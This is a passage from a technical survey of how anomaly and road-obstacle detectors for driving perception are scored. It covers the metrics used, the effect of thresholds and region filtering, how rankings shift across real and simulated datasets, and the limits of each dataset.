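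Camera detectors show the same disagreement. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ISSU, a large street-scene benchmark with labels for both known classes and anomalies. On its video frames with road obstacles, the detector UNO had a better AP than Pebal (56.1% against 48.9%) but a much worse FPR95 (92.3% against 23.8%).

A single design change can also improve one measure and worsen the other. SAFe averages its anomaly scores over whole segments of the image, then lowers the score wherever a second model detects road, pavement, vegetation or similar background. On relabelled images from LostAndFound, these steps improved AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%, possibly because the second model sometimes labels a small object as part of the road. The object's pixels would then drop to the lowest score in the image, which would reduce AP only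 slightly but raise FPR95 sharply if enough pixels were affected.

FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring few percent of the unknown pixels, which may be hard cases or labelling errors. If slightly more than 5% of the pixels labelled unknown belong to known things, such as the children in LostAndFound, a detector can only reach a 95% detection rate by flagging some of them. The 95% level is also just a convention, and two detectors with the same FPR95 can have very different false positive rates at a detection rate of 80%.

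### Large objects dominate pixel scores

A detector can have a 95% detection rate for pixels and still miss most of the objects. Suppose a test set contains one horse close to the camera, filling 95,000 pixels, and fifty bricks of 100 pixels each. A detector that flags the horse and none of the bricks has found 95% of the unknown pixels but missed 50 of the 51 objects. The labelled regions in the anomaly images of Chan and colleagues vary even more in size, from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts as much as about 7,000 of the smallest. When they grouped the regions by size, the small ones were much more likely to have no flagged pixels at all.

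The false positive rate also doesn't show where the wrongly flagged pixels are. A camera image of 2048 by 1024 pixels contains about 2.1 million pixels, so a false positive rate of 1% over the whole image means about 21,000 wrongly flagged ones. These could form one patch on a wall or hundreds of specks across the road.

Chan and colleagues therefore also score components, which are connected regions of pixels. For a labelled component $k$, they measure how well the prediction covers it with an adjusted form of intersection over union (IoU). Ordinary IoU divides the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together. The adjusted version, sIoU, is

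$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Here $\hat{K}(k)$ is the union of all predicted components that touch $k$, and $A(k)$ contains the pixels of all other labelled components. Removing $A(k)$ avoids penalising a prediction for also covering a neighbouring unknown object.

For a predicted component $\hat{k}$, they compute the component precision, the share of its pixels that lie on labelled unknowns:

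$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

where $K(\hat{k})$ is the union of the labelled components that it touches. A labelled component is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit $\tau$, and otherwise a false negative (FN). A predicted component is a false positive (FP) if its precision is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

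Since the choice of $\tau$ is arbitrary, Chan and colleagues average F1 over eleven values from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

In a hypothetical road scene, two crates sit side by side, each 10 by 10 pixels, with a one-pixel gap between them. Farther along is a 400-pixel sofa with a shadow next to it. The detector flags one 210-pixel rectangle covering both crates and the gap, 150 pixels in the middle of the sofa, and 30 pixels of shadow.

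- Each crate has an ordinary IoU of 100/210, or 0.48, because the rectangle also covers the other crate. Without the other crate's 100 pixels, the sIoU is 100/110, or 0.91.
- The sofa's sIoU is 150/400, or 0.375.
- The component precision is 200/210, or 0.95, for the rectangle, 1 for the region on the sofa and 0 for the shadow.

At $\tau = 0.25$, the crates and the sofa all count as found and the shadow is the only false positive, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. From $\tau = 0.40$ upwards, the sofa counts as missed, and F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. The average over all eleven limits is 0.72. The detector noticed all three objects, so this average also measures how accurately it outlines them.

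Component scores can reverse a ranking. In the 2021 obstacle results, the image resynthesis method of Lis and colleagues had a better FPR95 than road inpainting, which repaints patches of road and compares them with the camera image (4.7% against 47.1%). But road inpainting had a much higher averaged F1, at 40.2% against 9.5%. On the anomaly images, the best method at the time, the entropy detector with outlier training, had an AP of 85.5% but an averaged F1 of only 34.5%.

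### The effect of deleting small regions

Noisy score maps produce many tiny false regions, and each one counts as much as a large one in the F1 formula. By default, Chan and colleagues delete predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly task and 50 pixels in the obstacle task before they count components. They also published the results without this step. These are the averaged F1 scores, in percent, for three methods on the obstacle images, with the number of false positive regions at $\tau = 0.5$:

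| Method (2021) | F1 with deletion | F1 without | False regions with deletion | False regions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy with outlier training | 54.2 | 30.3 | 158 | 758 |
| SynBoost | 40.4 | 19.2 | 363 | 1,432 |
| Road inpainting | 40.2 | 9.3 | 586 | 4,789 |

SynBoost (an extension of image resynthesis) and road inpainting look equally good with the deletion, but SynBoost scores twice as high without it. On the anomaly images, the deletion made almost no difference except for one method that combined several networks. That method's false regions at the same limit rose from 1,511 with deletion to more than 1.5 million without it.

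Deleting specks is reasonable, and a car's software could do it too. For road inpainting, it removed about 4,200 false regions but caused four more obstacles to be missed. But Chan and colleagues chose the size limits by looking at the sizes of the labelled objects in the test, and they say openly that the step relies on this knowledge. Even so, the filter would delete a perfect outline of the smallest labelled obstacle, which has 18 pixels, or of the smallest anomaly, which has 122. In a car, the same filter would also delete a distant object until the car was close enough for the object to fill more of the image.

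### Should a flock of sheep count once?

A component score treats touching objects as one. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the anomaly images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* object by object and found 739 objects in the 262 connected regions, partly because some scenes show dozens of sheep. It uses a per-object AP instead, which requires the detector to output a separate mask and a confidence for each object. A mask counts as correct if its ordinary IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold, and the final score averages the AP over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

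The single rectangle over the two crates would match neither crate under this test, because its IoU with each is 48%, although both crates have an sIoU of 0.91. Chan and colleagues defend the more lenient treatment, arguing that a car needs to know which regions to avoid, not how many objects they contain. Nekrasov and colleagues reply, in effect, that the objects may move, and that a planner has to follow each one to predict where it will go. The lenient score seems sufficient for crates, but there is a case for the stricter one when the objects are sheep, which can move.

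The two kinds of AP can give the same detector very different scores. By September 2026, SAFe had a pixel AP of 95.9% in the anomaly task and 95.5% in the obstacle task, both about ten points above the best 2021 results. Its per-object AP on the relabelled versions was 17.7% and 41.7%. When Delić and colleagues required an overlap of only 50%, the figures rose to 26.3% and 66.7%, so imprecise outlines explain only part of the gap. Pixel AP can't rise much further on these images, but finding and separating individual objects is still difficult.

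Per-object scores also show the weakness on small objects. UGainS, the strongest method in the 2024 results, had a per-object AP of 34.43% for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 8.50% for smaller ones. Nekrasov and colleagues also report the number of predictions per image, because a method could match some objects by chance if it output enough masks.

### What open-IoU adds

All the scores so far ignore the segmentation model's ordinary work. A detector that flags a third of the road has damaged the car's picture of the road, even if it also found the sofa. Open-IoU measures this damage. At a fixed threshold $\tau_a$, every point with a higher anomaly score gets the label "unknown" and every other point keeps the label from the segmentation model. For each known class $k$,

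$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{\text{TP}_k}{\text{TP}_k + \text{FP}_k + \text{FN}_k}$$

where the counts now refer to points. A car point that the detector flags as unknown is a false negative for the car class. A sofa point that slips through with the label "car" is a false positive for it.

Suppose a scan contains 100 car points. The model labels 80 of them correctly and mislabels 10 points of other known classes as car, so the ordinary IoU is 80/110, or 73%. If the detector then wrongly flags 30 of the 80 correct points as unknown, and 5 points on an unknown object, a sofa, are labeled car, the open-IoU is 50/115, or 43%.

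Yan and colleagues found that LIDO had a mean IoU of 40.99% over the 19 known classes on the test scenes, and a mean open-IoU of 22.98%. Adding the detector therefore lowered the score by 18 points, or nearly half. The IoU for the unknown class was 1.07%, so of all the points that were unknown or flagged as unknown, only about one in a hundred was both.

Yan and colleagues report this last figure separately because the mean covers only known classes, so it can improve while the detection of unknowns gets worse. When they added a camera to Mask4Former3D and used the RbA score, the mean open-IoU rose from 9.58% to 11.27%, while the IoU for unknowns fell from 0.32% to 0.21%. A detector that never flags anything as unknown would lose very little open-IoU, because unknown points are too rare to lower the scores of many known classes.

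Open-IoU also depends heavily on the threshold, so a score reported without one is not much use. On ISSU's video frames with general anomalies, Delić and colleagues report open-IoU at two thresholds, one that wrongly flags 5% of known pixels and one that catches 95% of unknown pixels. At the 5% false-alarm threshold, UNO scores 55.2% and Pebal 55.7%. At 95% detection, UNO scores only 9.8% and Pebal 46.2%.

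### Scoring only the road

Scoring the full frame instead of only the road can also change which detector looks better. PixOOD, which de Martino and colleagues scored both ways in July 2026, compares image patches with stored prototypes of the known classes. Its features come either from DINOv2, as in the figures given earlier, or from the newer DINOv3. The results on LostAndFound, in percent, are:

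| Features | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, full frame | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46 | 1.81 | 0.20 | 70.49 |
| DINOv3 | 78.86 | 14.61 | 0.31 | 62.11 |

The ranking also depends on the scored area. DINOv2 is better by both measures on the road, and DINOv3 is better by both in the full frame, though the full-frame AP is so low that the ranking there may not mean much. A road-only table would not show this reversal to someone choosing between them.

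Part of the drop in AP occurs only because obstacles are rarer in the full frame than in the scored region. Chan and colleagues count about 0.12% of all LostAndFound pixels as obstacles and about 15% as labelled road surface, so obstacles make up about 0.8% of the scored region. There, DINOv2 catches 95% of obstacle pixels at a false positive rate of 1.81%, which gives a precision of about 29%. If the rest of the image had the same false positive rate, precision would fall to about 6% because there would be more known pixels to flag. At the actual full-frame rate of 70.49%, it falls to 0.16%. Rarity therefore accounts for a fivefold drop in precision, and false alarms beside and above the road account for a further factor of nearly 40.

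De Martino and colleagues call the road-only protocol optimistic. It assumes that the exact road boundary is available. In LostAndFound and the obstacle images, annotators drew the boundary by hand. A car would have to infer it with its own perception system, which is least reliable around an unknown object. If the segmentation model labels a sofa on the road as wall, a filter that discards everything outside the road could discard the sofa. Road inpainting also takes the road region as an input, so its good obstacle scores depend on this assumption in both the method and the scoring.

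A useful test would include scores under both protocols, and preferably under a third that takes the road region from the car's own segmentation model. None of these scores would give false alarms per hour of driving, because measuring that rate requires continuous recordings.

### Thresholds chosen with the test labels

To count components, someone has to pick a threshold for the anomaly score. By default, Chan and colleagues pick the one with the best pixel F1 on the test set itself:

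$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta \; \frac{2\,P(\delta)\,R(\delta)}{P(\delta) + R(\delta)}$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the precision and the detection rate at threshold $\delta$. Computing this requires the correct answers for every test image. A car on the road has no such answers, so it can match the resulting figure only by luck.

In the ten-pixel example at the start, fixing the threshold in advance could lower detector B's F1 from 89% to 57%. Its best threshold is just below 0.70, where it flags the sofa and the manhole cover and has an F1 of 8/9. If its developers had chosen 0.78 from earlier recordings, it would flag the manhole cover and only two sofa pixels. AUROC, AP and FPR95 would be the same in both cases because the ranking of the pixels would not change.

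Choosing thresholds in this way is defensible because it treats every method the same and separates the quality of the scores from the skill of whoever sets the threshold. Chan and colleagues also let competitors submit their own finished masks. For the six methods they examined, the component F1 at $\delta^*$ was at most 4.1 points below the best that any threshold could give. This makes $\delta^*$ a fair basis for comparing methods, but it also confirms that the published figures are close to the maximum each method could reach by changing the threshold.

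FPR95 has the same flaw, though few papers mention it. Finding the threshold that catches exactly 95% of the unknown pixels also requires the test labels. In practice, developers would fix the threshold in advance, and the detection rate could be 97% or 80%.

Yan and colleagues come closer to this situation in their open-IoU results, which use thresholds set to catch 95% of the unknown points in their validation scenes. Mask4Former3D with RbA has an FPR95 of 100% on the test scenes, which implies that a threshold set to catch 95% of the unknown points there would flag every known point and make its open-IoU zero. With the validation threshold, its open-IoU was 9.58%, so some known points kept their correct labels.

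An evaluation that fixes the threshold in this way should report both the detection rate and the false positive rate measured on the test scenes, since either can change when the scenes do, for instance from day to night.

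## Which datasets of real road scenes exist, and how much do they test?

The scenes used for these scores come from about a dozen public datasets, several of which share images. They include LostAndFound, BDD-Anomaly, OoDIS, ISSU and DriveOSS, all mentioned earlier. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* contains two more, RoadAnomaly21 for the anomaly task and RoadObstacle21 for the obstacle task. Xia and colleagues applied their three-part rule for unknowns to another, ComsAmy. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) explains that Fishyscapes LostAndFound is a subset of LostAndFound that avoids people and other objects known from Cityscapes.

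*CODA* (2022) gathers unusual objects from existing driving data. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded STU (*Spotting the Unexpected*) with a laser scanner and eight cameras. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents ISSU, a dataset of Indian roads.

Where a dataset has separate parts for training and testing, the table counts only the test frames.

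| Dataset | Year | Sensor | Test frames | Separate scenes | Kinds of unknown | Conditions | Private labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 2016 | Stereo camera | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | Clear | No |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 2019 | Camera | 275 | 12 | 7 | Clear | Yes |
| BDD-Anomaly | 2019 | Camera | 810 | 810 | 3 | Clear, rain, snow, night | No |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | Various cameras | 100 | 100 | 26 | Clear, snow | Yes |
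| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | Camera | 327 | 8 | 31 | Clear, snow, night | Yes |
| CODA | 2022 | Camera, laser | 1,500 | Up to 1,500 | Over 30 | As in the source drives | No |
| OoDIS | 2024 | Camera | Reused from three sets above | None new | None new | As in those sets | As in those sets |
| STU | 2025 | Laser, 8 cameras | 8,022 | 51 drives on 6 streets | One label for all | Clear | Yes |
| ISSU | 2025 | Various cameras | 980 single images, 1,140 video frames | 103 video clips | One label for all | Day, low light, rain | No |
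| ComsAmy | 2025 | Various cameras | 468 | Up to 468 | 48 | Clear, rain, night, frost, fog, blizzard, sandstorm | – |
| DriveOSS | 2026 | Laser, 6 cameras | 3,759 | 16 drives | 6 broad groups | Clear, cloudy, rain, snow, night | No |

Most of the figures for the datasets up to 2021 come from Chan and colleagues. Other papers count differently, so comparisons of size and variety are safest when the same people counted every dataset. For LostAndFound, Chan and colleagues count 9 kinds of object, while *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) gives 37 and Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues give 42. The larger counts probably use finer categories or include LostAndFound's training images. Nayal and colleagues count 412 images in RoadObstacle21 because they include 85 from an extra track with night scenes and extreme weather.

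### Why frame counts mislead

Chan and colleagues count almost four times as many test frames in LostAndFound as in RoadObstacle21, but less than a third as many kinds of object. LostAndFound's 1,203 frames come from 13 scenes, about 93 per scene, because its makers sampled them densely from video. A dataset of small obstacles in the same comparison has even more frames per scene, with 491 test frames, two scenes and six kinds of object.

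Suppose a car drives towards a crate and records 90 frames, and the detector misses the crate in every one. The test contains 90 failures, all of the same crate on the same road in the same light. The crate grows from a few pixels to several thousand, so the frames do test detection at different distances. But they are weak evidence about whether the detector would find a ladder, or the same crate on gravel.

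For a similar reason, Laskar and colleagues labelled only 1,140 of their 21,118 video frames. According to their supplement, a typical clip lasts 8.5 seconds at 25 frames per second, and they chose about ten frames from each, spaced so that the object appears at roughly even steps as the car approaches. STU has about 157 frames per test drive and DriveOSS about 235. The 3,759 test frames of DriveOSS therefore come from just 16 drives of around 23 seconds each, so one difficult drive makes up about 6% of the test.

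A dataset can also have many scenes but few kinds of object. BDD-Anomaly has 810 scenes, but its unknowns are all motorcycles, bicycles or trains. RoadAnomaly21 has 26 kinds of object and a new scene in every image, but only 100 images. That averages about four images per kind, too few to tell whether a detector has trouble with, say, carriages or just with one difficult photograph.

### What each source of images leaves out

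RoadAnomaly21 and ComsAmy consist of photographs from the web. For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues started from an earlier collection by Lis and colleagues, removed poor images and those without a clear road scene, and added 68 new ones. Web photographs show animals and odd vehicles from many countries, which no research team could easily arrange. But people tend to upload these photographs because of the odd object in them, so the object is often large. Unknown objects fill about 14% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 13% in ComsAmy, compared with 0.12% in RoadObstacle21. Collectors also have to choose what to search for, which probably favours objects that are easy to name.

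Some of the test photographs taken from the web may have been used to pretrain CLIP or DINOv2, which is another problem when testing detectors built on these models. Keeping the labels private doesn't prevent this overlap, because the pretraining doesn't need anomaly labels.

Researchers placed the objects on the road for LostAndFound, RoadObstacle21 and most of STU. For STU, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues recorded on quiet, low-speed roads with a team of four: a driver, someone to place the objects, and a spotter at each end of the road. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object. The procedure is sensible, but it keeps other traffic out of the test. Laskar and colleagues rate the clutter in LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21 as "none" and in ISSU as high. On an empty road, a detector can do well by flagging anything that interrupts the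 asphalt, but this would work less well among handcarts and market stalls.

Staging also lets researchers make sure the objects are new to the model. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues searched their training data for things that have no class of their own, such as benches, rubbish bins and advertising posts, and chose test objects that don't overlap with them. They also avoided the kinds of debris labelled in nuScenes, a large driving dataset. This makes the objects' novelty more convincing, but it excludes some of the obstacles a car is most likely to meet.

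BDD-Anomaly creates its unknowns by withholding some classes from training. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports a split of 8,000 labelled images into 6,280 for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing, with the withheld classes in the test images. The unknowns appear in real traffic and weather, and the images need no new labels. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues list another such set, Vistas-NP, with 11,167 images and four withheld classes. However, the withheld classes are ordinary road users. A motorcycle has wheels and a rider and moves with the traffic, much like things the model has learned, so a detector that does well on motorcycles may not do well on a mattress.

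Unusual objects met by chance are the most realistic test, but they are rare. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues recorded several hours of ordinary driving and got only two of STU's 70 sequences that way, one of them showing a bucket on a highway. CODA takes its scenes from other teams' recordings, with 1,057 from ONCE, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, and has about four unusual objects per scene. Mean average recall measures how many objects a detector finds and how well its boxes fit them, and in 2022 standard object detectors scored at most 12.8% on CODA. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues argue that some of the objects CODA counts as unusual, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data.

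For ISSU, annotators searched existing images of Indian roads for objects within two metres of the road that could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. The objects they found included tyres, water tanks, piles of stones, animals and deep potholes. Laskar and colleagues put auto-rickshaws and banners in the ignored region because they are so common on Indian roads.

Images with such objects went into the test set and the rest into the training set, so both sets come from the same collections and possibly the same streets. For the video part, the researchers picked 103 of 1,140 videos that showed objects already present in the single images. The videos add a cheaper type of camera and a moving viewpoint, but few new kinds of object.

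### Hidden labels and leaderboards

If the test labels are public, developers can adjust a detector until it does well on those images. Chan and colleagues publish the images of RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 but keep the labels private. Developers upload their detector's output to a server, which computes the scores for a public leaderboard. They receive labels only for 10 extra anomaly images and 30 extra obstacle images, to check that their files work. Fishyscapes also has a hidden test part, and Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues hold back the labels for 51 of STU's 70 sequences.

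Scores on open and hidden images can differ a lot. Xia and colleagues tested a method called RPL with their own additions, which include computer-generated unknown objects for training. On the 30 open obstacle images, this version of RPL had an AP of 97.3%, compared with 92.8% for another method, Mask2Anomaly. On the hidden obstacle images, it had 84.5% and Mask2Anomaly had 93.3%. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, Mask2Anomaly scored 69.4% on the open images but only 46.0% on the hidden ones.

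These drops make it risky to choose a detector by its score on an open validation set. They don't prove that anyone tuned a method to the open images. The hidden images may be harder, and with only 30 images the order of two methods can easily change by chance.

Teams can tune their methods to a test even when its labels are hidden. They can look at the public images and choose training outliers that resemble the objects in them. They can also submit many versions and publish the best, unless the server limits submissions. If a team submits 20 equally good versions whose scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.9 points above their true level on average. In the RoadObstacle21 results that Delić and colleagues published in September 2026, the four best methods are within 1.3 points of one another. Chan and colleagues themselves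 warn that researchers could end up designing methods that overfit their tests.

People who make a benchmark know its images better than other entrants do. Chan and Rottmann, who co-wrote *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, had developed the entropy detector that won both tasks in 2021, and 105 of the obstacle images came from the paper that introduced road inpainting. Other teams have since outperformed both methods, so this familiarity seems to matter little for the current results.

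STU has a subtler version of this problem. Its annotators used the baseline detectors' output to find objects they had missed while labeling. The baselines often flagged things that appear in the training data without a class, and the annotators moved these to the ignored region. This improved the labels, but it also stopped these detections from counting as false alarms for the baselines. If a later detector flags different objects of this kind, they still count as false alarms.

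### Do rankings carry over from one dataset to another?

Chan and colleagues ran the same detectors on four datasets in 2021. These are some of the AP scores, in percent, with LostAndFound in the version without known objects and Fishyscapes represented by its open validation images:

| Method (2021) | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
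| Entropy with outlier training | 85.5 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 55.0 |

The entropy detector won easily on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, but SynBoost beat it on the other two sets, and road inpainting also beat it on LostAndFound. Lower rankings varied more between datasets. Embedding density came fourth of eleven methods on LostAndFound and last on RoadObstacle21. Mahalanobis distance came third of ten on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and ninth on RoadAnomaly21.

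Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the full list of methods, the correlation is 0.67 between the rankings on the two obstacle sets (RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound) and 0.44 between those on the two anomaly sets.

The backgrounds explain some of this. LostAndFound uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes and shows similar German streets. This helps embedding density and Mahalanobis distance, which both flag departures from the Cityscapes data. A developer who tested only on LostAndFound would have chosen embedding density over image resynthesis, even though image resynthesis is far better on RoadObstacle21.

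In the September 2026 comparison by Delić and colleagues, their own method, SAFe, has the best AP on RoadObstacle21. UNO, an earlier method Delić also worked on, still has the best AP on RoadAnomaly21. AP doesn't measure speed, and SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, which is much too slow for a moving car.

The next table shows these results beside those on ISSU, again as AP in percent. EAM, like RbA, scores whole regions instead of single pixels. The ISSU scores are for models trained on Cityscapes.

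| Method | RoadObstacle21 | ISSU video, obstacles | RoadAnomaly21 | ISSU single images, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.5 | 85.8 | 95.9 | 32.1 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 37.9 | 94.5 | 56.4 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 49.1 | 96.3 | 55.5 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 54.5 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 11.4 |

The five methods score within seven points of one another on RoadObstacle21, but their scores span 48 points on the obstacles in ISSU's video of Indian roads, where PixOOD moves from last place to second. For anomalies anywhere in the image, SAFe drops from second place to fourth. The methods differ much more on Indian roads than on the leaderboard, where their scores were close except for PixOOD's on RoadAnomaly21.

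Some of the drop may come from the training data, because Chan and colleagues let participants choose their own. ISSU lets us measure this effect because Laskar and colleagues tested the same methods on the same images after training on Indian roads instead of Cityscapes. UNO's AP on the single images rose from 55.5% to 71.4% with the Indian training data, and its FPR95 fell from 92.9% to 3.0%.

With Cityscapes training, UNO caught 79% of the unknown pixels at a false positive rate of 5%, despite its FPR95 of 92.9%. Laskar and colleagues found that both UNO and RbA reach a detection rate of about 80% with few false alarms, but the rate then barely rises until the threshold is so low that they flag a large part of the image. SAFe has a lower AP on these images but a much better FPR95, at 16.9%.

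The video remains hard even for models trained on ISSU. Laskar and colleagues report that the best AP any method had reached by 2025 was 94.5% on RoadAnomaly21, 74.8% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and 45.2% on the anomalies in ISSU's video. These figures aren't strictly comparable because unknowns are much more common in RoadAnomaly21. Laskar and colleagues attribute the low video result mainly to the consumer dashcam, which produced poorer images than the cameras used for the training data.

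Nekrasov and colleagues built OoDIS by adding object labels to three older datasets. Three methods rank in the same order on all of them, with SAFe ahead of UGainS and UGainS ahead of Mask2Anomaly. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, for example, their per-object AP was 32.6%, 27.1% and 11.7%, respectively.

Camera results are a poor guide to laser results. In 2021, averaging an ensemble of several networks gave the lowest AP of any method on the camera dataset RoadAnomaly21. On the laser dataset STU, an ensemble of three networks has the best AP, although it is only 5.17%. Maximum logit has an AP of 0.95% on STU, and RbA, one of the strongest camera methods, has 0.81%. Yan and colleagues used the same type of network on DriveOSS, where RbA was ahead with 12.57% to maximum logit's 10.41%. By AUROC, maximum logit is ahead on both datasets. These results make it hard to choose between the two scores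 for a third laser dataset.

### Why known classes are harder in DriveOSS's test scenes

Yan and colleagues recorded DriveOSS in town centres, pedestrian zones, rural roads, car parks and industrial areas. They placed some of the unknown objects on or beside the road and came across others while driving. Of the 52 drives, 19 contain only known classes, with nine used for training and ten for validation. The other 33 also contain unknown objects, with 17 used for validation and 16 for testing.

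The drives with unknown objects follow different routes from those without, and the validation and test drives with unknown objects also come from separate places. If the routes overlapped, a network could learn the buildings and hedges along a street and score them as familiar in the test. Its measured false alarm rate would then be lower than its rate on a new street.

The new places and conditions also make ordinary segmentation harder. The table gives the mean IoU over the 19 known classes, in percent:

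| Model | Validation, known classes only | Validation with unknowns | Test with unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 58.35 | 45.59 | 40.99 |
| LCPS-lidar | 51.94 | 40.61 | 33.75 |
| LCPS-lidar with camera | 54.05 | 38.78 | 34.00 |
| Mask4Former3D | 34.98 | 45.74 | 31.11 |
| Mask4Former3D with camera | 48.44 | 31.56 | 28.46 |

These figures exclude all points on unknown objects, so labelling a chair as a car doesn't lower them directly. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to environmental and appearance shifts. Their frame counts support this, since about 29% of the frames in the known-class validation set come from conditions other than clear weather, compared with 53% in the test set. Adding a camera to Mask4Former3D raised its mean IoU by 13.46 points on the known-class validation drives but lowered it by 2.65 points on the test drives.

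The objects in the scenes probably matter too. LIDO's IoU fell from 73.9% to 15.0% for trucks and from 81.3% to 56.5% for road, but rose slightly for buildings. Each class has the same weight in the mean, so a few unusual trucks can lower it noticeably. Weather alone doesn't easily explain why Mask4Former3D without a camera did almost 11 points better on the validation drives with unknown objects than on those without. Its IoU for people rose from 15.5% to 75.6%. Each set has so few drives that the difference may depend on which people and objects happened to be on the street.

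The same shifts affect the anomaly scores. A network that recognises a snowy road poorly may well give it a high anomaly score, so weather or a new place could cause some of the false alarms in DriveOSS. Clear-weather drives supply 77% of the unknown points in the test but only 47% of the frames. The pooled detection rate therefore mostly reflects clear weather, while about half of the frames that can produce false alarms come from other conditions. Researchers would need recordings of the same objects on the same route in different weather to separate the effects of weather, place and object.

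## How are test scenes made with simulators, pasted objects and image generators?

A simulator can show the same object on the same street in several kinds of weather, which is hard to arrange with a real car. Artificial scenes can also save a lot of labelling. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, cite a figure of 3.3 hours per image for labelling real photographs of difficult conditions.

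Researchers make test scenes by rendering the whole scene, pasting an object into a photograph, inserting a shape into a real laser scan, or using a diffusion model to generate or edit an image. Each method can leave traces that a detector may respond to instead of the object's novelty.

### Rendering a whole scene

Many rendered test sets come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Pani (2025), in *A new benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation in driving scenes*, a master's thesis, describes the work step by step:

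1. Pani downloaded 3-D models of objects such as a fan and a football, gave them surface textures and added them to CARLA's library.
2. For each run, a script picks a town and one of 21 combinations of light and weather at random. It then adds pedestrians and a car with three cameras and a laser scanner.
3. The script puts up to three objects at a random point on the car's planned route.
4. The car drives until it hits the objects, and the script saves images for as long as an object is in view.

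For every camera image, CARLA can output a second image that gives the identity number of the object visible at each pixel. Pani's script uses these numbers to label the pixels of added objects, so nobody has to trace outlines by hand. Someone still has to decide which objects count as unknown. Pani's 33 object types include a bicycle, which is also one of the training classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues spent several months adapting CARLA to make StreetHazards, the rendered companion to BDD-Anomaly. They used three towns for 5,125 training images, a fourth for validation and two more for 1,500 test images. Only the test images contain unknown objects, which come from 250 3-D models. The engine renders each object together with the street, so the lighting matches. The labels have a flaw similar to the one with Pani's bicycle, because the unknowns include fire trucks and trailers, which arguably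 belong to the training class "vehicle".

MUAD shows how much a renderer can vary. Its 10,413 images come from software that follows light through the scene and then simulates how the camera sensor turns it into digital values. The software simulates every raindrop, with sizes and falling speeds taken from measurements of real rain, and treats fog as a volume that scatters light. Franchi and colleagues know of no standard scale for bad weather in driving scenes, so they chose the amounts of rain, snow and fog by eye. A third of the images show night. Nine classes, including bears, moose, motorcycles and food stands, appear only in the test images:

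| Weather | Images without unknown objects | Images with unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 551 | 1,668 |
| Moderate fog, rain or snow | 605 | 1,552 |
| Heavy fog, rain or snow | 602 | 1,421 |

Another 102 test images show the sun directly overhead. With this layout, researchers can separately measure how weather affects ordinary segmentation and the detection of unknowns. In the 2022 results for one network, the AUROC of the maximum softmax score was 86% in normal weather, 63% in moderately bad weather and 60% in severe weather.

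*SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of shift more strictly. One of its CARLA subsets has rain and fog but only known classes. Two others have unknown objects but only clear weather, with trucks and buses in one and small obstacles such as boxes and traffic cones in the other. These subsets show each effect by itself, but not whether rain makes a box harder to detect. Only the accident scenes, with overturned vehicles and people lying on the road, combine unusual content with bad weather.

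A simulator also gives researchers control over the training data. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) argue in *AnoVox* that any large set of real recordings will contain unlabelled strange objects. They therefore generate training data from a written definition of normal, which covers the car and its sensors, the towns and weather, and the other road users. A detector trained only on these data is certain not to have seen the test objects before. The definition includes only noon and sunset lighting, so a night scene would itself count as abnormal.

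AnoVox has camera and laser data. Its labels divide the space around the car into small cubes so that researchers can compare detectors that use different sensors. The comparison by Bogdoll and colleagues used cubes with half-metre sides. Each cube can hold only one class, so a small object is sometimes missing from the labels even though the simulator has its exact position.

Simulators can't label everything automatically. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) uses CARLA to stage events such as a child running away from a guardian. Every object in such a scene may be ordinary, so identity numbers can't be used to label the anomaly. The researchers instead label every frame as anomalous from the first one in which the event is unmistakable to the end of the clip.

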